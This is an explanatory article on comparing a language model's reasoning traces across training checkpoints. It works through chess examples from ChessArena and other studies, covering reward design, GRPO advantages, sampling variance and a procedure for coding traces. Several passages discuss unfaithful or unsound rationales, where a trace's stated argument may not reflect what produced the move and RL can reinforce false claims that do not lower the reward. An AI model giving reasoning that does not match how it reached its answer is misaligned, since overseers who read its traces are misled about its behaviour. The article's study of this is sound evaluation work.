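# Reading a Model's Reasoning Across Training Stages: Methods, and What the Traces Do and Do Not Show

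## What does it mean to compare a model's reasoning at two stages of training?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many recent models write out some working before they answer, and researchers call that text a reasoning trace. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely each next token is. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and each checkpoint runs like any other model. In a same-input comparison, a researcher gives an early checkpoint and a late one the same question and reads what each one writes.

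People compare a model's reasoning at two stages of training because a rise in its test score from, say, 30% to 60% doesn't show what changed in its method. If the early trace wanders and mentions a piece that is not on the board, while the late one lists some options and rejects all but one, a reader may conclude that the model has learned to weigh options. The ChessArena project printed early and late traces of this kind for a chess-playing model. Companies interpret traces in a similar way. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* treats the internal "thoughts" of its Gemini 3 models as revealing strategic reasoning about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The traces may well mention these considerations, but that alone doesn't establish whether the models used them to choose their moves.

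### A chess position as the shared input

Here is a small position that will serve as the input, in the notation that most chess software accepts, Forsyth–Edwards Notation or FEN:

`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/r4PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 1`

The eight groups separated by slashes are the board's rows, from row 8 on Black's side to row 1 on White's. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's (K for king, R for rook, P for pawn), and a digit is a number of empty squares. The `w` means White is to move, and the remaining fields cover special rules and move counts. Each side has a king, a rook and three pawns, and Black's king is on the square g8, behind its own pawns.

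Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation represents a move by its starting square and destination. White's best move is `e1e8`, which moves the rook up the board to attack the king. The king has nowhere to go, so White wins by checkmate.

White has exactly 20 legal moves here. A short program can list them, and a chess engine can score each one. An engine searches through possible continuations and evaluates the positions they lead to; Stockfish is the one that most studies use. It reports its evaluations in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, a benchmark for language models, converted these into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess, a chess website:

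$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}-1\right)$$

where $c$ is the evaluation in centipawns. The conversion matters because the same loss in centipawns can be trivial or serious. Going from 1,000 centipawns ahead to 800 costs about 2.5 percentage points, while going from level to 200 behind costs almost 18.

Researchers use such numbers to label moves in different ways, so a model's "move quality" can look rather different depending on the measure. Kolasani and colleagues count a drop of at least 20 points as a mistake and one of 30 as a blunder. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) counts any drop of at least 10 points as a mistake. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) instead ranks all the legal moves, giving the best a score of 1 and the worst a score of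 0. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the second-best move in the position above earns about 0.95, although it turns an immediate win into a roughly level game.

Chess suits the comparison of traces because much of what a model writes about a position is either true or false. Both players see the whole board, so anyone can check a claim that a rook stands on a2 or can reach a8. An engine can also rank every legal move. In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, but there is seldom a ranked list of every answer the model might have given. Engines give evaluations and lines of play but no reasons, which is why Bhaskar and colleagues call them "silent experts". An engine therefore cannot confirm or refute a sentence such as "this makes White's pieces more active".

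A comparison of two checkpoints should also keep the input fixed, including how the board is shown and whether the model can see the legal moves, because an illegal move counts for more against a model that had a list of legal ones. Studies differ in what they provide. Dionisopoulos and colleagues gave their model a drawing of the board in plain characters. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform where models play each other, described a set-up with a FEN string and the history of the game but no list of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues let the model ask for the board and for the legal moves.

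### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage, the model is trained on an enormous body of text to raise the probability it gives to each next token. That text includes game records and chess books, which contain some good moves and a lot of discussion of chess. Pretraining does not favour a strong move over a weak one that people often play.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with example responses, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce those responses. A checkpoint from this stage therefore tends to write like its examples, which can be peculiar. Dionisopoulos and colleagues built one set in which the response to a board was only the best move, and another in which it was a line of four to six best moves, counting each side's turn separately, with the resulting change in evaluation. Other sets contained explanations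 from larger language models, or a search through possible moves that a program had put into words. The choice of examples has a large effect on what a model's early traces look like, so a bare early trace may reflect the examples more than any inability to reason about the position.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works on responses that the model writes itself. A program scores each one, typically by looking only at the final answer, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. The model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

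$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose a model produces four rollouts for the position above, and the reward is 1 for `e1e8` and 0 for anything else.

| What the trace contains | Move | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rook attacks the king on row 8, and the king has no free square | `e1e8` | 1 | +1 |
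| Black's rook cannot move, so nothing can stop the attack on row 8 | `e1e8` | 1 | +1 |
| Both kings are shut in behind their pawns, so White should make room | `h2h3` | 0 | −1 |
| White's king guards a1, so the rook is safe there | `e1a1` | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage, without grading individual sentences. Training therefore reinforces the false statement that Black's rook cannot move as strongly as the correct account of the checkmate. In the other rollout, it discourages the true observation about the two kings as strongly as the nonsense about a1, where Black would capture the rook and give checkmate.

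The group also sets the size of the push. Had only one of the four found the checkmate, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of the others about −0.58. Had all four found it, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have taught nothing. (GRPO's original form also has a bias connected with the length of responses, which Dionisopoulos and colleagues avoided by using a variant.)

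RL still affects the reasoning. Over thousands of groups, the kinds of sentences that help the model find good moves will appear more often in rewarded rollouts, and training will reinforce them. False sentences that lead to bad moves will tend to disappear. But this process doesn't discourage a false sentence that doesn't make the moves worse, as with the immobile rook. To discourage those, developers have to reward intermediate steps or the text itself.

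### A trace is one draw from many

A checkpoint given the same position twice will usually write two different traces. The model assigns a score $z$ to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have about 99% and 1% at 0.3, and 67% and 33% at 2. Kolasani and colleagues ran most models at 0.3, while Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used each provider's default. Since each token affects all the later ones, a different word early on can change the rest of the trace.

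A printed pair of traces is then a sample of one from each checkpoint. If the checkmate appears in 40% of the early checkpoint's traces and 60% of the late one's, there is a 36% chance that only the late trace in a pair contains it and a 16% chance that only the early one does. In the second case, the reader would see a decline even though the model had improved.

Researchers describe the spread of answers with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each response to a given problem is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

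$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.2$ chance of solving a problem on each try, its pass@1 is 20%, its pass@4 is 59% and its pass@16 is 97%. If RL then raises $p$ to 0.6, the model succeeds three times as often on a single try, but before RL it already found the answer almost every time when given 16 tries. RL has made an answer the model could already reach much more common. A reader who sees one failed early trace and one successful late trace could easily mistake this for a new ability.

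### Four properties of a rationale

A trace's rationale is its argument for the chosen answer. Here is an invented one for the same position: "Black's rook on a2 is pinned to its king, so it cannot come back to defend. Moving the white rook to e8 is therefore checkmate." A piece is pinned if moving it would expose its own king to attack.

The answer is the best possible, since `e1e8` is checkmate. The rationale is also plausible, meaning that it would convince many readers, because it uses the right vocabulary and its conclusion is true. But it isn't sound, which would require its claims and inferences to be correct. Black's rook isn't pinned and can move freely along its row and column. The move is still checkmate because the rook happens to have no square where it could stop it.

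The text doesn't show whether the rationale is faithful, meaning whether it reflects what actually produced the answer. The model may have recognised a very common checkmate pattern without relying on the pin at all. Or it may really have dismissed Black's defence because of the imaginary pin, in which case the rationale is faithful but wrong. A rationale can also be flawless but unfaithful, if the argument played no part in the model's choice.

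Dionisopoulos and colleagues use "unfaithful" in a narrower sense, for reasoning that is inconsistent with the chosen move, such as a trace that argues for `h2h3` and ends in `e1e8`. A reader can spot this from the trace alone. The rationale about the pin passes this check because it leads to the chosen move, but it might still have had nothing to do with the choice.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 groups of chess studies, kept separate categories for the quality of moves, the correctness or usefulness of explanations, and the faithfulness of reasoning. It also did not treat strong moves alone as evidence that a system looks ahead. That caution seems right, judging by the results of Bhaskar and colleagues, who had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, grade explanations from several systems on a scale of 1 to 5. C1-4B, a small model trained to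 explain chess, scored 4.94 for fluency but lost all 32 of its games. Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, QUEEN, which joins a language model to a chess network, had the lowest fluency score, 4.45, and played by far the best chess.

Fluency is only one part of plausibility. The grades for conceptual coherence are closer to soundness, since they cover the correct use of chess ideas and the absence of hallucinations (claims that are false of the position). QUEEN, the strongest player in the group, got 2.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and graded its own work, so the size of the gap is open to doubt. Bhaskar and colleagues nonetheless accept that QUEEN is weak in this area, and suggest that false claims about patterns can carry over from one round of its training to the next.

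### How well language models play chess now

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and only the differences between ratings have meaning. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Ratings from different groups of players don't share a scale (see the note on the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*).

At the end of 2025, language models still played chess poorly. Kolasani and colleagues had more than 50 models play an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Models trained for reasoning won 45% of their games on average. The others won under 1%, mostly because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move. OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, had the best result against a real engine, a rating of 758 on the Chess.com scale.

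General models have since become much stronger at chess. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues rated Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. The median grandmaster, a holder of the game's highest title, is at 2730, and the median FIDE Master, two titles lower, is at 2470. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore score about two points in a hundred games against a typical grandmaster. A separate leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, lists the newer GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867, with a range of 1637 to 2098, after only 11. These ratings are at the level of a good amateur, though they vary considerably between models.

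Scores on chess puzzles have risen similarly. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a model must find the single best move in each of 100 new positions. No leading model reached 40% when the test came out in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Five experienced human players scored between 40% and 75% on samples of 20 puzzles that were somewhat harder than the full set.

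QUEEN reached a rating of 2697 with about 4 billion parameters, but it isn't a general model, because its representation of the board comes from a dedicated chess network. Rating differences between its checkpoints can be misleading. Its rating rose by 915 points over seven rounds of training, but fell from 2539 to 2434 between the fifth and sixth checkpoints. By the error formula that Kolasani and colleagues use, 32 games leave an uncertainty of at least 120 points either way, so the fall may be chance. The 130-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol may also be chance.

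Studies of training often use models far weaker than any of these, because researchers need a model they can train themselves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It played chess too badly for RL to be worth starting, so they first taught it some chess with SFT.

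## What did the ChessArena comparison of early and late traces show?

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) built a platform where language models play chess against each other, then trained their own chess model, Qwen3-8B-Chess. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters. Before this training, Qwen3-8B was rated lower on the platform than a program that picks legal moves at random.

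In an appendix, the ChessArena paper prints an early and a late trace from RL on the same position, and a late trace on a different position. It presents the late traces as evidence that the model had begun to verify its reasoning and calculate further ahead. The printed text supports only part of this. On the shared position, the late checkpoint chooses a much better move, but its check of that move is nearly meaningless. On the other position, the model correctly judges that giving up its queen is bad, then double-checks and gives up the queen anyway.

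### From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-8B-Chess

The SFT had two rounds. The first used about 12,300 short examples of general chess material, including forum discussions and exercises in converting between notations. Without this round, the model failed to produce valid rollouts in RL. The second round used 21,278 full answers from four larger models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), each with an analysis of a position and a move. Liu and colleagues kept an answer only if its move was among Stockfish's top three, but they did not filter the analysis for correctness. They also added 652 examples in which a model corrected itself after failing to give a legal move.

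RL then used a modified form of GRPO on 56,000 positions from Lichess, with eight rollouts per position. The reward for a rollout was

$$R = 0.1\,f + 0.3\,l + 0.6\,t$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer is in the required format, $l$ is 1 if the move is legal and $t$ is 1 if it is one of Stockfish's top moves. All three are otherwise 0. A legal but mediocre move therefore earns 0.4 and a top move earns 1, whatever the analysis above it contains.

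The choice of reward made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top moves, training quickly collapsed, probably because the model received rewards too rarely to learn from them. They also tried a reward based on a move's rank among all the legal moves, similar to the one Dionisopoulos and colleagues used. After training on 10,000 positions with that reward, the model chose a top-three move only 12.7% of the time even when given the legal moves, compared with 14.8% for random choice.

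With the final reward function, average reward and average response length both rose during RL. Liu and colleagues took both increases as a sign that strategic reasoning was improving. The rise in reward is decent evidence that the moves were improving, but responses can get longer for reasons unrelated to quality.

The "early" trace comes from early in RL, after both rounds of SFT, so the model that wrote it had already been trained to imitate the analyses of much larger models.

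### A free bishop

The shared position comes from move 69 of a game, with White to play:

`4k3/2R5/8/P6K/2p4b/2P2P2/P7/8 w - - 5 69`

```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . . R . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  P . . . . . . K
4  . . p . . . . b
3  . . P . . P . .
2  P . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The `b` on h4 is Black's bishop, which moves diagonally. White's king is next to it and can take it with `h5h4`. Black's only other pieces, the king on e8 and the pawn on c4, can't recapture, so White wins the bishop without losing anything.

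The early checkpoint instead chose `c7c8`, which attacks Black's king with the rook (a check). In its trace, Black replies by moving the king to d7 or e7, and White continues the attack after either move. But from d7, Black's king attacks the rook on c8, while White's king still attacks the bishop. If White takes the bishop, Black takes the rook, and if White moves the rook to safety, Black does the same with the bishop. White cannot gain time with another check, because the only checks available are on c7 and d8, where Black can capture the rook. White's best choice is probably to take the pawn on c4 with the rook and let the bishop escape.

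The early trace is also wrong that the check forces the king to move, since Black could block it by putting the bishop on d8.

The late checkpoint took the bishop, which is clearly the better move. The early checkpoint's move gives up a bishop's worth of material but may barely reduce White's chance of winning, because White can still end up with a rook and four pawns against a lone bishop, which should be an easy win.

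Both texts begin with the same sentence about analysing the position carefully and describe the board in almost the same words. They then go through key observations, candidate moves and an evaluation before giving a move. Both copy all 19 legal moves from the prompt.

This structure probably comes from SFT. The appendix also contains an answer by Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the four models that supplied the SFT examples, and it opens with the same sentence and has the same headings for candidate moves and evaluation. In the early trace, the model already surveys its options before choosing, so a reader who saw only the late trace might wrongly credit RL with teaching it to do so.

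The main difference is in how the traces describe the moves:

| | Early trace | Late trace |
|---|---|---|
| `h5h4` | One of four king moves that head for the centre or support the pawns | The king captures the bishop |
| `c7c4` | The rook moves down its column | The rook captures a pawn |
| False or confused claims | The bishop attacks a pawn on g3, "which doesn't exist yet"; the rook may be able to promote | `c7c5` takes the rook to c6; the rook could control useful columns from d7, e7 or f7 |
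| Chosen move | `c7c8` | `h5h4` |

(Only pawns can promote. On d7, e7 or f7, the rook would be next to Black's king with nothing protecting it, so Black would simply take it.)

Liu and colleagues call the early analysis "fundamentally sound" but shallow, and write that the model should have put winning material ahead of threatening the king. The trace doesn't show the model weighing the two. It lists the winning capture and the capture of the pawn on c4 without identifying either as a capture. A simpler explanation is that the early checkpoint often failed to work out what a move would do, and that RL improved this. Captures are often among the best moves, so a reward for top moves would tend to reinforce text that identifies captures. This explanation is a guess based on one trace per checkpoint. Liu and colleagues don't give the training steps of the checkpoints or explain how they picked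 the positions, which limits what the examples can show.

The late trace also contains the "systematic verification" that Liu and colleagues highlight. The model checks whether anything protects the bishop. It considers the reply `g5g4`, finds no Black pawn on g5, and concludes that the bishop is unprotected. But a pawn on g5 would protect the bishop by capturing on h4, not by moving straight ahead to g4. The absence of that pawn also doesn't rule out protection by other pieces, so the model should have checked Black's king and the pawn on c4.

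The model then "confirms" the move by repeating that the bishop isn't protected, and gives this as the reason White's king will be safe on h4. The conclusion is true and the move is excellent, but the argument is unsound.

### A queen for a rook

The other late trace concerns a more complicated position, again with White to play:

`2bq2k1/5p2/p4rn1/1pb1pNQ1/2p1P1P1/2P5/PPB2PN1/4R1K1 w - - 1 30`

```
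8  . . b q . . k .
7  . . . . . p . .
6  p . . . . r n .
5  . p b . p N Q .
4  . . p . P . P .
3  . . P . . . . .
2  P P B . . P N .
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Here `q` is a queen, which moves any distance along a row, column or diagonal, and `n` is a knight, which moves two squares in one direction and one to the side. Players usually value a queen at about nine pawns, a rook at five and a knight or bishop at three.

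The model evaluates six moves, and its descriptions of five of them contain errors. It correctly describes only `g5f6`, in which White's queen takes Black's rook. It predicts that Black's knight will recapture, so that White gains a rook and loses a queen, and it correctly calls this "a bad trade".

But the trace continues with a follow-up. After "Wait, let's double-check", it describes White's other pieces becoming active and concludes that the trade is good after all. It counts White as getting a rook and a knight for the queen, although in its own line the knight has just taken the queen and is still on the board. It then lists five moves, ending with a White knight winning Black's queen, and labels the sequence forced. The model plays `g5f6`.

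| What the trace contains | What is true of the board |
|---|---|
| A knight on h6 would attack the rook on f6, and Black could just move the rook | The knight would give check, so Black would have to move the king |
| A knight on g7 would attack a pawn on g7 | There is no pawn on g7 |
| Black's knight on g6 must recapture on f6 | A knight on g6 cannot reach f6 |
| Black has no other way to recapture | Black's queen can go from d8 to f6 through the empty square e7 |
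| White's knight wins the queen by moving to e8 | Black's queen is on d8 throughout the line, and e8 is empty |

The line depends on an impossible knight move. Black's queen would actually take White's queen, leaving White with a rook for a queen and no follow-up. In the trace, Black's queen is already gone at one point, but White captures it three moves later.

Liu and colleagues cite the repeated verification and longer calculation in this trace as a case of "enhanced analytical rigor". They add that the model used this method to find "what it determined to be the optimal solution", without endorsing the move themselves. They don't report how Stockfish rated it.

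The trace does support the weaker claim that the late checkpoint sometimes writes out sequences of moves and returns to its earlier judgements. That could be useful in a model that tracked the board correctly, but in this trace the model's first judgement was right and the extra work reversed it. The example also can't show that the behaviour is new, because there is no early trace for this position.

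In training, a rollout like this one would still have earned a reward of 0.4 for a legal move in the right format, assuming the move wasn't among Stockfish's top choices. GRPO would make such rollouts less likely if enough of the other rollouts for the position produced a top move.

### What the scores add

The scores come from far more responses than the three traces. Liu and colleagues tested the choice of moves on 1,000 positions and basic knowledge of the board on 200, and they also used 1,008 puzzles. All figures here are percentages:

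| Measure | Qwen3-8B | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-three move, legal moves listed | 13.4 | 23.4 | 40.2 |
| Legal move, legal moves listed | 96.2 | 96.9 | 92.9 |
| Top-three move, no list | 2.1 | 13.3 | 20.2 |
| Legal move, no list | 9.8 | 66.3 | 87.6 |
| Names the piece on a given square | 36.0 | 70.5 | 79.0 |
| Precision in listing a piece's legal moves | 14.1 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Recall in listing a piece's legal moves | 18.8 | 45.3 | 50.1 |
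| Puzzles solved | 1.4 | not reported | 10.5 |

When the prompt listed the legal moves, RL raised the share of top-three moves from 23.4% to 40.2%. With 1,000 positions, that increase is much too large to be due to chance. The model still scored far below Maia-1100, a program built to play like a human amateur, which reached 78.3%.

The improvement without the list looks different on closer inspection. Liu and colleagues also measure how much better a chosen move is than the average legal move:

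$$\text{MAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Q_i-\bar{Q}_i}{\bar{Q}_i}$$

MAR is the move advantage rate, $Q_i$ is the chance that the model's side wins after the chosen move in position $i$, and $\bar{Q}_i$ is the average of that chance over all legal moves. An illegal move has $Q_i = 0$, so it contributes −100%.

Without the list, RL raised the MAR from −22.1% to −1.2%, a gain of 20.9 percentage points. The share of answers without a legal move fell from 33.7% to 12.4%, which removed 21.3 points of penalty and accounts for the entire gain. The legal moves together contributed about +11 points both before and after RL, even though there were many more of them after it.

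The top-three rates show a similar pattern. Among legal answers, the share of top-three moves rose from 20% to 23% without the list, but from 24% to 43% with it. This comparison is imperfect, because a model that fails on many positions may find legal moves mainly in the easier ones. The figures without the list are also less certain than the others, because a separate table in the same paper reports 57% legal moves and a top-move rate of 30% for what seems to be the same SFT model. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

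RL therefore seems to have made the model much better at choosing among legal moves when it was given a list of them, but without the list, the model mostly got better at producing a legal move at all. The prompt for the bishop position includes the list, and if the training prompts did too, the model mostly practiced choosing from one. That would fit the late trace, where the model goes down the list and labels each move. The ChessArena project page reports a similar gap for Seed-Coder-8B-Chess, a second model trained with SFT and RL, which found a top-three move 29.5% of the time with the list and 12.4% without it.

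In the test of basic knowledge, the model receives a board and a square and must name the piece there and list its legal moves. Precision, the share of listed moves that are legal, was 51.9% before RL and 52.6% after, so almost half of the moves the model listed were still illegal. With precision that low, one would expect errors like moving a knight from g6 to f6.

RL seems to have taught the model something about legality, since its success rate at finding a single legal move on its own rose from 66.3% to 87.6%. But the reward requires only one legal move per position, so a model can earn it by favouring moves that are easy to get right, without learning every move each piece can make. The larger gain in naming pieces, 8.5 points, is at the edge of what chance could produce with 200 questions.

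The final model's puzzle score suggests that its calculation is still limited. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the solution is right. The model solved 10.5% of all puzzles, with 31.5% solved in the easiest group and none in the hardest. The original model solved 1.4%, but Liu and colleagues give no puzzle score for the SFT checkpoint, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from SFT and how much from RL.

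In full games with the legal moves listed, the model's rating rose from 1612 after SFT to 1776 after RL. The final model played only 16 games, and the 95% interval for its rating runs from 1593 to 1959, so the rise could be due to chance. Without the list, its rating was 1472, slightly below the random player's 1524, and 31% of its attempted moves were illegal.

The 1,000 test positions are also a complication, because Liu and colleagues used the final model to help select them. To get a mixture of difficulties, they had it answer each position eight times. They labelled a position easy if the model found a top-three move at least six times, medium if it found one three to five times, and hard if it never did. The easy and medium positions make up 40.2% of the set, which is exactly the final model's score with the list. That may be a coincidence, but the score clearly depends on how many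 positions of each kind they included. The selection could also have made the improvement over the SFT checkpoint look larger or smaller than it would on ordinary positions.

### A second lesson from the list of legal moves

Liu and colleagues noticed that some models write less when they have the list of legal moves, often giving a move with no analysis. They suggest that the list may hold these models back, and give Qwen3-235B-A22B as an example. In an opening position, it answered `e4e5` without any reasoning when it had the list. Without the list, it wrote a page of analysis and chose `f1c4`, which they consider better.

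This compares two prompts rather than two checkpoints, but it raises the same problem about reading traces. The analysis is well organised, with five candidate moves and a verdict on each, but it wrongly states that material is equal. White is a pawn down and could win the pawn back at once by taking on d4 with the knight. The model rejects this because Black's queen would supposedly recapture, but a Black pawn on d6 blocks the queen's path. So even if `f1c4` is better than `e4e5`, the analysis dismisses the natural capture for a false reason.

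This is also why both checkpoints need the same prompt. Here, the list alone reduced a full page of analysis to a single move.

### Logic puzzles

Liu and colleagues also tested whether chess training helps with other kinds of reasoning. The clearest gain was on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of puzzles where the solver uses a list of clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and what their job is. The score rose from 25.9% for Qwen3-8B to 30.4% after chess SFT and 48.0% after chess RL. On medium-sized puzzles, it rose from 12.1% to 55.4%.

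To explain the gain, they compare the original and final models' answers to three puzzles. They describe the final model as more systematic and more likely to check its work. This comparison covers more training than the chess one, since the final model has gone through both SFT and RL.

In the puzzle with four houses, the final model did better. The original model stated that Alice is not in the second house and then put her there. The final model worked through the clues, ran into a contradiction, went back and reached the correct answer. It then correctly checked that answer against each of the ten clues, a far better check than the one in the bishop trace. Perhaps it helps that the prompt states the clues, whereas a chess model has to work out which pieces protect which squares.

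On the other two puzzles, the final model ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. In the six-house puzzle, it correctly placed the lover of country music in the second house, but then ruled out that house for the "super tall" person because country music was already there. Taste in music and height are separate attributes, and in the solution the same person has both. The model also reversed a clue, placing the super tall person to the left of someone instead of to the right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model failed to correct itself in this case.

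In the five-house puzzle, the model misread the clue that two houses separate the Norwegian from Alice, listing pairs of positions with only one house between them. When it later reached a contradiction, it wrote that it might need to adjust, tried another arrangement and began a table. The printed text never returns to the misread clue, and the new arrangement still breaks it. Liu and colleagues nonetheless present this as an example of the model detecting and correcting an error. The ChessArena project page makes the stronger claim that the model's reasoning has become "more rigorous" and leads to better answers, and it cites this puzzle as an example of adjustment.

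The original model got all three puzzles wrong, so getting one right and leaving two unfinished is still an improvement. The benchmark scores are much stronger evidence than three examples. But the examples don't establish that more steps and more checking caused the gain, because the two unfinished answers have plenty of both.

Further experiments suggest the gain isn't specific to chess RL either. When Liu and colleagues followed chess SFT with RL on mathematics, the model scored 42.4% on ZebraLogic, compared with 28.0% for RL on mathematics without chess SFT. So the SFT seems to have prepared the model to benefit from RL on either subject, possibly because it taught the model to write longer, more orderly analyses. The gap between 42.4% and the 48.0% reached with chess RL is weak evidence about which subject works better, because the amounts of data differed (10,000 mathematics problems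 against 56,000 chess positions).

Reasoning showed little sign of general improvement. Liu and colleagues mention a gain on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, but the score rose only from 18.6% to 19.3%, a difference of about a fifth of one problem. Scores on three other tests, which covered programming, predicting what code does, and reading comprehension, fell by one or two points.

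### The limitations that Liu and colleagues give

Liu and colleagues are more cautious when discussing limitations than when commenting on the traces. They note that the SFT data may contain flawed reasoning that happens to end in a good move, because they filtered it by the move alone. The late trace about the bishop would have passed that filter even though it mentions a pawn that isn't on the board.

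The ChessArena paper also acknowledges that the model plays poorly without a list of legal moves, and that it may still depend on memorisation rather than "genuine strategic understanding". It suggests that a model with 8 billion parameters may be too small for such understanding, and that additional pretraining on chess might work better than the first round of SFT.

The RL trained the model on single moves, not whole games. Liu and colleagues argue that Stockfish has already looked many moves ahead when it picks the top moves, and say they lacked the resources to train on longer sequences. The model can therefore be rewarded for a move whose value depends on a long line of play, even though it only has to name the first move of that line.

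## How should traces be sampled and compared across checkpoints?

A printed pair of traces like the one in the ChessArena paper can look like progress even when training has changed nothing. Suppose that a behaviour, such as considering the opponent's best reply, appears in 20% of a model's traces both early and late in training. If a researcher draws one trace from each checkpoint, the chance that only the late one contains the behaviour is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the researcher does this for ten positions, the chance of finding at least one such pair is

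$$1-(1-0.16)^{10}\approx 0.83$$

The reverse pair, in which only the early trace considers the reply, is equally likely, but someone looking for signs of learning has little reason to print it. Most readers also look for more than one behaviour. If five unrelated behaviours each appear in 20% of traces at both checkpoints, a single pair has a 58% chance of showing at least one of them only in the late trace.

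Counting all ten pairs largely fixes this. Suppose six of the ten pairs differ. If training has had no effect, each of the six is equally likely to favour either checkpoint, so all six will favour the same one only about 3% of the time. A split of four to two or wider will occur 69% of the time, so a four-to-two split is very weak evidence that training had an effect.

### A procedure

Say the question is whether RL made a chess model more likely to consider the opponent's best reply. A careful comparison would go roughly like this:

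1. Choose the positions before reading any traces, for instance by drawing 100 at random from games that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Give both checkpoints the same prompt, temperature and length limit.
3. Draw several rollouts per position from each checkpoint.
4. Remove anything that identifies the checkpoint, and shuffle the traces.
5. Have at least two coders label the traces independently, using written definitions.
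6. Measure how well the coders agree, then reveal the checkpoints and compare the rates.
7. Publish all the traces, or a random subset, along with the counts.

Researchers should choose positions before reading the traces, because afterward they will know which positions give the impressive ones. They should also write the definitions beforehand, or at least base them on traces excluded from the final count.

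### Keeping the conditions equal

Conditions are easy to change by accident. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models on 200 short logic problems. They ran the non-reasoning models at a temperature of 0 and left the reasoning models at their default settings. They also printed one response from each of two related Qwen models, but to different problems, one about the Eiffel Tower and Socrates and the other about recycling. The main results are averages over three runs of the whole set, so they don't depend on these examples. But a reader can't tell from the two responses how much of the difference in style comes from the models and how much from the problems.

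Length limits can matter even more. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering the limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,096 substantially reduced the accuracy of models that write long responses. If RL makes traces longer, a tight limit will cut off more traces from later checkpoints. Researchers should count the cut-off traces separately, because the behaviour might have appeared after the cutoff.

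Both checkpoints should be sampled at the same temperature, but one temperature may not be enough, because a finding may hold only at that setting. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) sampled at temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and looked for points where a trace abandons one strategy for another. For the smallest model, they saved 20 checkpoints per run, one every 50 training steps, and gave each checkpoint the same 500 mathematics problems. With eight rollouts per problem at each temperature, that came to 320,000 traces.

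The number of rollouts overstates the amount of independent evidence. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so its eight rollouts for a problem should be nearly identical.

### How many rollouts

*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single trace is "fundamentally inadequate" for interpreting a model's reasoning and that researchers should study the distribution of traces a prompt can produce. The paper does this by resampling, or having the model continue many times from the same point. How many samples a comparison needs depends on the claim.

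The claim that a behaviour is new requires evidence that it was absent before. If it never appears in $n$ independent traces, the highest rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

At any higher rate, a run of $n$ traces without the behaviour would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Traces, none with the behaviour | Upper bound on its rate |
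|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |

A behaviour that appears in none of 20 traces from the early checkpoint could still have a true rate of one in seven. If it then appears in 3 of 20 traces from the late checkpoint, that isn't good evidence of change. If the two checkpoints had the same rate, all three occurrences would fall in the late traces about 12% of the time. With five occurrences, the chance is 2.4%.

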